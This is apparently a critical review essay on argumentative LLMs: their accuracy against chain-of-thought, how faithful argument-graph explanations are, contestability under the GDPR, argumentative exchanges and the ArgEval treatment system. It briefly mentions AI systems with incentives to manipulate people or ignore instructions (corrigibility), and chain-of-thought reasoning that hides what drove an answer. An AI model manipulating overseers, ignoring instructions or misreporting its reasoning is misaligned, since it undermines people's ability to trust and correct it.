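| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.74, 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62, 0.65 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.74, 0.76 | 0.83, 0.80 |

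They concluded that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain-of-thought. That is fair, if slightly generous. With an estimated base score and whichever depth performed better, ArgLLMs beat chain-of-thought in five of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, tied in one and lost in 16. Three of the five wins were Mixtral's, and Mixtral was one of the two models used to choose the prompts. Most of the losses were by five points or fewer, and with 500 claims a gap of two or three points could easily be chance.

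These models are long superseded, and the group's later work hasn't fully updated the comparison. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared four ways of scoring the arguments, using GPT-4o mini and two smaller models. Asking the model for a number worked best in 25 of 36 set-ups and was never significantly worse than the best method. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Retrieval and Argumentation Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, treat a forecast as a claim about the future and have several AI agents bring evidence for and against it. In February 2026, Dejl, Gorur and Toni still described ArgLLMs as competitive with chain-of-thought in *ArgLLM-App*.

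An outside test with a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was less favourable. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) used 2,186 questions about real debates, such as which side won a court case or changed more of the audience's minds. The ArgLLM got 65.7 per cent right at depth 1 and 64.6 per cent at depth 2, compared with 74.4 per cent for direct questioning and 75.6 per cent for chain-of-thought.

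The task did not suit ArgLLMs very well, because predicting who won a debate is different from judging whether a claim is true. Han and colleagues also tested only the version with a neutral base score. Their own method, which builds its arguments around what each speaker said and starts from another model's estimate of the answer, reached 78.4 per cent. It fell to 74.8 per cent with a neutral start, and to 72.4 per cent when they also scored arguments and links together, as ArgLLMs do. The base score therefore accounts for some of the ArgLLM's deficit, but the generic arguments it produces probably account for more.

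### How much of the verdict the graph explains

The case for ArgLLMs rests more on their explanations than on their accuracy. Freedman and colleagues claim that a fixed rule makes these explanations faithful, citing Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". Chain-of-thought has no such rule. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a pattern in the examples given to a model, such as the correct option always being "(A)", could push it towards the wrong answer, and that its written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

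The argument graph in an ArgLLM faithfully explains the last step, where no hidden factor can change the verdict. A language model supplies the text and every estimated score, and the graph cannot show why it gave one argument 0.9 and another 0.5, just as a spreadsheet shows how its figures are added up but not where they came from. Rudin wanted interpretable models to replace opaque ones in high-stakes decisions, whereas an ArgLLM keeps the opaque model and adds an interpretable one on top.

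The claim's own base score is often the most important of the unexplained numbers. GPT-4o's accuracy on MedClaim was 0.74 and 0.76 with a neutral base score, against 0.83 and 0.80 with an estimated one. Asking the model for a confidence figure, without any arguments, already gave an accuracy of 0.82, so the arguments added almost nothing to the accuracy of its own estimate on that dataset. Mixtral's results on TruthfulClaim support the method better, since the arguments raised accuracy from 0.77 to as much as 0.81.

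Zhou and colleagues' results show even more clearly that respectable accuracy doesn't mean the arguments were good. With Gemma 2 on StrategyClaim, when the claim started with a neutral base score, the three more elaborate ways of scoring arguments had accuracies of 0.45 to 0.54, about what guessing would achieve. When the model estimated the base score instead, the same methods reached 0.63 to 0.70.

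Freedman and colleagues' introductory example has the same weakness. It concerns the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. Under the DF-QuAD formula, the claim must have started at about 0.71, because the same arguments would have raised a neutral starting score only to 0.575. The verdict would therefore still be "true" if both arguments were deleted. This means the arguments would do badly on the comprehensiveness test described by Shanklin and colleagues, even though the complete graph, including the base score, is sufficient to reproduce the verdict. An honest explanation would start with the model's fairly high initial score for the claim, then show that the arguments raised it slightly.

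The share of verdicts that arguments change is a better guide to their role than accuracy, and Han and colleagues report something close to this for their own method. When the starting estimate was at least 80 per cent confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Their figures imply roughly 1,270 such cases, so the arguments reversed fewer than 5 per cent of these verdicts. The arguments helped most when the starting estimate was close to 50 per cent.

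In the same study, Han and colleagues gave a language model the whole graph, including the scores, and asked it to make the final decision. It got 75.1 per cent right, against 78.4 per cent for the formula. Because the formula is a fixed rule, its decisions were also easier to check.

Faithfulness also does not make an ArgLLM robust. DF-QuAD always gives the same result for the same graph, but Freedman and colleagues ran their models at a setting that makes the text vary between runs. A second run could produce different arguments and scores, and perhaps the opposite verdict, with an equally faithful explanation. A user who sees only one graph cannot tell that another run might differ.

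A designer who wants the verdict to depend only on the arguments can use a neutral base score, which removes the largest unexplained number and leaves only the arguments' scores. This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on MedClaim by nine points at depth 1 and four at depth 2. In Zhou and colleagues' results, it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by five to ten points across the three datasets.

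## Explanations that people can question and correct

A faithful explanation may show that a decision was wrong, and the person it affects then needs a way to get it changed. Leofante and colleagues use the example of a bank that decides on loans with three rules:

- An applicant who has a job and has taken no career breaks is in continuous employment.
- An applicant in continuous employment gets the loan.
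- An applicant who is not in continuous employment does not get it.

Suppose the bank refuses a woman who has a job but took two career breaks for parental leave. A counterfactual explanation, in the wording Toni used in a 2024 talk, would tell her, "Had you taken no career break the mortgage would have been granted". This is true but not much use to her, since she cannot undo the breaks. The rules give her more to object to, because the first one treats parental leave as a gap in employment, and she can argue that this is biased against people who take it.

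Leofante and colleagues distinguish three things that somebody might challenge:

- The output: an applicant objects to the refusal itself, perhaps with evidence that her employer encouraged the breaks for training. She does not strictly need an explanation to do this.
- The reasoning in one case: the applicant objects to how the first rule applies to her, so she has to know what the rule is.
- The whole model: a regulator or bank manager objects to the rule for all applicants, which requires an explanation of how the model works in general.

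People can challenge an output or the reasoning in one case, which corrects a single decision (local contestation), or they can challenge the model, which also changes later decisions (global contestation).

A contestable system needs an explanation method, a way for the two sides to interact, and a means of redress, which in this case might be a new exception for parental leave. The person challenging the system needs grounds, such as proof of why she took the breaks. Leofante and colleagues argue that computational argumentation can cover all of this, but they concede that combining the parts into a complete system will take considerable engineering.

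They also distinguish contestability from corrigibility, the study of how to keep AI systems open to correction by their overseers. Corrigibility research focuses on systems that have incentives to manipulate people or ignore instructions. A loan model has no such incentives, and the usual problem is that applicants have no way to correct it.

### The legal right to contest

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It permits such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and get a human to intervene. The OECD's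 AI principles and the UK's framework for AI regulation also call for people to be able to challenge outcomes.

This is a good reason to build explanations that people can use, but the GDPR does not require the AI system itself to handle complaints. A bank could comply by giving a trained employee the power to overrule the model. Toni acknowledges this difference in the talk, saying that contesting an output with a human is a regulatory challenge, while contesting it directly with the AI may also be a computational one. Article 22 also does not cover many of the programme's medical uses, because a decision is not solely automated when a doctor takes advice from a model but decides for herself.

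### Argumentative exchanges

The group's most detailed account of the interaction comes from Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*. An exchange between a machine and a person works as follows:

1. Each has a private graph of arguments about the same claim, with its own base scores. A final strength above 0.5 means that they accept the claim, and one below 0.5 means that they reject it.
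2. If they disagree, they take turns to copy an attack or a support from their private graph into a shared one.
3. The other side adds anything new to its own private graph and decides what base score to give it.
4. Both recalculate. The exchange ends when they agree or when neither has anything more to contribute.

Rago and colleagues give a numerical example in which letters stand for the arguments. The table uses their numbers, with wording from the loan case added as an illustration.

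| Argument | Role | Machine's base score | Applicant's base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank should grant the loan | Claim | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Her work record makes her a risk | Attacks the claim | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| She can afford the repayments | Supports the claim | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| People with gaps in employment default more | Supports "risk" | 0.6 | Unknown to her |
| Her gaps were parental leave | Attacks "risk" | Unknown to it | 0.6 |
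| She has large savings | Supports "afford" | Unknown to it | 0.5 |

Under DF-QuAD, the claim starts with a strength of 0.336 for the machine and 0.712 for the applicant, so they disagree. They first share the two arguments they both already have, which changes neither strength. The machine then adds the point about defaults. The applicant is sceptical and gives it only 0.2, which lowers her strength for the claim to 0.648. If she had given it 1, her strength would have fallen to 0.432 and she would have accepted the refusal.

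On her turn, her strongest unused argument is the one about parental leave, which she and the machine both score at 0.6. If she uses it, the strength the machine calculates for the claim rises only to 0.42, so it still rejects the loan. If she mentions her savings instead, with a score of 0.5, that strength rises to 0.546 and she and the machine agree. Rago and colleagues conclude that the strongest argument is not always the most effective.

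The loan version of the example also shows a weakness in treating contestation as conflict resolution. The applicant gets her loan, but the machine never processes her objection about parental leave, so the next parent without savings will be refused.

Rago and colleagues tested the method in simulations, with no human participants. In each of 1,000 runs per set-up, they generated 30 arguments, gave each side a graph of 15 and set the base scores at random. When the machine gave its single best argument to a simulated person who never replied, 5.4 per cent of the disagreements ended in agreement. Giving four arguments raised this to 13.9 per cent, and a fifth didn't help. When simulated confirmation bias made the person mark down the machine's arguments by 0.2, the rate fell to 8.6 per cent.

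With the same bias, letting both sides argue raised the rate to 18.8 per cent, even though the machine gave every new argument from the person a base score of 0. Some of this gain came from the machine making more arguments, since a limit of four arguments reduced the rate to 11.9 per cent. The rate rose to 42.2 per cent when the machine gave the person's arguments a base score of 0.5, and to 55.5 per cent when it gave them a score of 1.

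Almost all of that last increase came from the machine adopting the person's view. The machine's original view prevailed in 79.3 per cent of agreements when it rated new arguments 0, but in only 20.4 per cent when it rated them 1. As a share of all runs, cases where the machine adopted the person's view rose from 4 to about 44 per cent, while cases where the person adopted the machine's view fell from 15 to about 11 per cent. Rating new arguments 1 produced more agreement, but the simulations had no correct answers, so they cannot show whether the agreed views were right.

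The framework also assumes that both sides are honest and agree on which arguments attack or support which. The second assumption is strong for contested decisions. A bank might accept that the breaks were parental leave but deny that this affects the risk.

### Changing an ArgLLM's verdict

ArgLLMs offer users a simpler way to contest a verdict, by editing the graph directly. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which an ArgLLM wrongly judged a claim false. The attacking argument had a score of 0.9 but contained a fallacy. Reducing the score to 0.5 changed the verdict to true.

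They proved that, under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of a favourable argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of an unfavourable one never increases it. An argument is favourable if it supports the claim or attacks something that counts against it. The same guarantee covers adding arguments. There is no such guarantee when a user tells a language model that it has made a mistake.

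In the earlier DF-QuAD example, a claim with a base score of 0.5, a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6 had a final strength of 0.6. If a user lowers the supporter to 0.5, attack exceeds support by 0.1 and the claim's final strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes from true to false.

However, "never lowers" includes cases where the claim does not change at all. Suppose the claim also has a second supporter with a strength of 1. The combined support is then 1, and the claim stays at 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.7 even if the user cuts the first supporter's score to 0. If the second supporter is at 0.95, cutting the first from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the claim only from 0.695 to about 0.688. Freedman and colleagues note that another formula, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee, in which such changes always affect the claim.

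This matters mainly for graphs with more arguments than the original ArgLLMs generate. ArgLLM-App, the group's web application, can generate up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument. According to Dejl and colleagues, users can change an argument's score with a slider, add their own arguments, or type information into a chat for the system to turn into arguments. They can also choose quadratic energy instead of DF-QuAD.

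The guarantee does not remove the risk of manipulation. A user can move a sound argument's slider to 0 without giving a reason, although a challenge needs grounds according to the position paper. A bank would need someone to decide which changes to accept, and that person would do much of the work a human reviewer does now.

### From one case to later ones

Correcting an ArgLLM's graph affects only that graph, so the language model can make the same mistake in the next case. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), Dejl, Williams and Toni address this with a system called ArgEval, which they tested on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

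ArgEval first uses a language model to extract possible treatments from four clinical guidelines, of which the researchers kept nine treatments. The model then builds a general graph for each treatment, containing arguments for and against it, their base scores, and the conditions under which they apply. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a brain region with a critical function or the patient is too frail.

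A language model extracts facts such as age and tumour location from each patient's case. The program then removes the arguments in the general graph whose conditions the patient does not meet, and DF-QuAD scores the rest. A correction to an argument in the general graph therefore carries over to every later patient to whom that argument applies.

The test used 360 synthetic patients, one for each combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of general health, three tumour locations and two sexes. An oncologist helped write the rules that labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The table compares ArgEval with asking a language model directly for a score and with a version of ArgLLMs adapted to the task. All three methods had access to the guidelines. The ranges cover different settings of each method.

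| Method | Labels matched, gpt-oss-20b | Labels matched, Qwen3-30B | Output tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 87.8% | 86.3% | 5.4–6.6 |
| Adapted ArgLLMs | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% | 19.9–25.8 |
| ArgEval | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% | 0.6–2.3 |

ArgEval needs much less computation than the other methods because it builds its graphs once and reuses them. With its best settings, it is about as accurate as they are. But its accuracy varies enormously between settings, so a hospital would have to find a good one before relying on it.

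The measure of accuracy is also lenient. Scores from 0.5 to 1 match "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 match "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 match "not recommended". If the endpoints count, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. The researchers also checked how well each method ranked the treatments, with 1 being a perfect score. The ArgEval variant with the most matches scored 0.977, compared with 0.953 for direct questioning with the same model.

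Unlike ArgLLMs in most tests, ArgEval did better with a neutral starting score of 0.5. This is encouraging for faithfulness, because the final score then depends more on the arguments. The variants that used the neutral score matched more labels and ranked treatments better in six of eight comparisons. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment with a high general score may still be wrong for a particular patient. The lenient measure may explain part of the difference in matches, but probably not the difference in rankings.

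#### Correcting one case

To demonstrate global contestation, Dejl and colleagues took a variant with middling accuracy and corrected its advice for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. It had ranked a high dose of radiotherapy and surgery, both unsuitable, above a drug that was a reasonable option. They made two changes:

- In the general graph for the high dose, they raised the scores of the arguments against it and lowered those in favour, which brought its final strength just below 0.5.
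- They reworded the descriptions of two patient facts, so that the language model would recognise that a tumour in the thalamus ruled out surgery.

These changes raised the share of matching labels across all patients from 80.1 to 87.8 per cent, which is about 250 more of the 3,240 labels. The ranking score rose less, from 0.965 to 0.978.

This striking gain from one case shows that a correction can spread to others, but it probably overstates what to expect in practice. A third of the synthetic patients had tumours in the thalamus, so a fix for one was bound to be relevant to many others. The researchers also knew the system well and had the correct answers. A mistaken correction would spread just as easily, so it is more important to control who can edit a general graph than who can edit a single patient's.

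### Evidence from users

The group has tested explanations on people several times, but these studies provide little evidence about whether people can use an argument graph to correct a mistake. In *Argumentative explanations for interactive recommendations* (2021), Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues varied the explanations a recommender system gave its users. The users generally preferred more information, but their tastes differed, which supports offering several kinds of explanation. However, the explanations people prefer may not be the ones that help them spot an error.

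In a later healthcare study, *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) measured understanding as well as preference. They showed 94 members of the public and 69 medical students explanations of cancer risks calculated by QCancer. Each explanation used one of two methods rather than an argument graph. SHAP averages each factor's influence over many combinations of the others. Occlusion-1, which is simpler, changes one factor at a time to a healthy baseline and reports how the risk changes.

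The participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more than SHAP, but much of this seems to have been a preference for text over charts. Members of the public rated their understanding at 5.6 out of 10 for the SHAP charts, 5.5 for the Occlusion-1 charts and 6.6 for the same Occlusion-1 information in text. The medical students' trust ratings did not follow this pattern, so text may not suit everybody.

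More worryingly, when participants had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, only the medical students looking at Occlusion-1 did reliably better than guessing, and the researchers found no clear difference between the two methods. As the researchers say, the question may have been too hard. Still, people who misread an explanation are likely to challenge the wrong thing, and their own ratings of how well they understood it would not reveal the misreading.

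A 2020 experiment that Toni described in the 2024 talk provides better evidence that people can correct a model. A text classifier had learned from biographies to tell surgeons from nurses, and the data contained few female surgeons or male nurses. Online workers looked at word clouds showing what parts of the network responded to, and judged whether each one suggested a surgeon, a nurse or either. The method, called FIND, lets people disable the parts they consider irrelevant and then retrains the rest of the model. This reduced the gender bias. However, the workers answered one simple question at a time rather than following a chain of attacks and supports, which may be why the method worked.

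Argument graphs require more effort from their users. Dejl and colleagues sensibly limit ArgLLM-App to at most two layers of arguments below the claim, "to avoid overloading the users". But if each argument above the bottom layer has four supporters and four attackers, the graph already contains 73 arguments, including the claim. Neither the original ArgLLM experiments nor the ArgEval study tested the systems with users, which both papers leave to future work.

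Toni and three co-authors acknowledge in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) that existing benchmarks mostly test isolated tasks, such as extracting arguments from text. They ask whether argumentation-based systems save time, or whether inspecting and correcting the arguments takes longer than working alone. They also ask whether people and AI make fewer errors together than either does alone, how easily people can find and correct mistakes, whether those corrections carry through the rest of the reasoning, and whether the process takes more or less mental effort.
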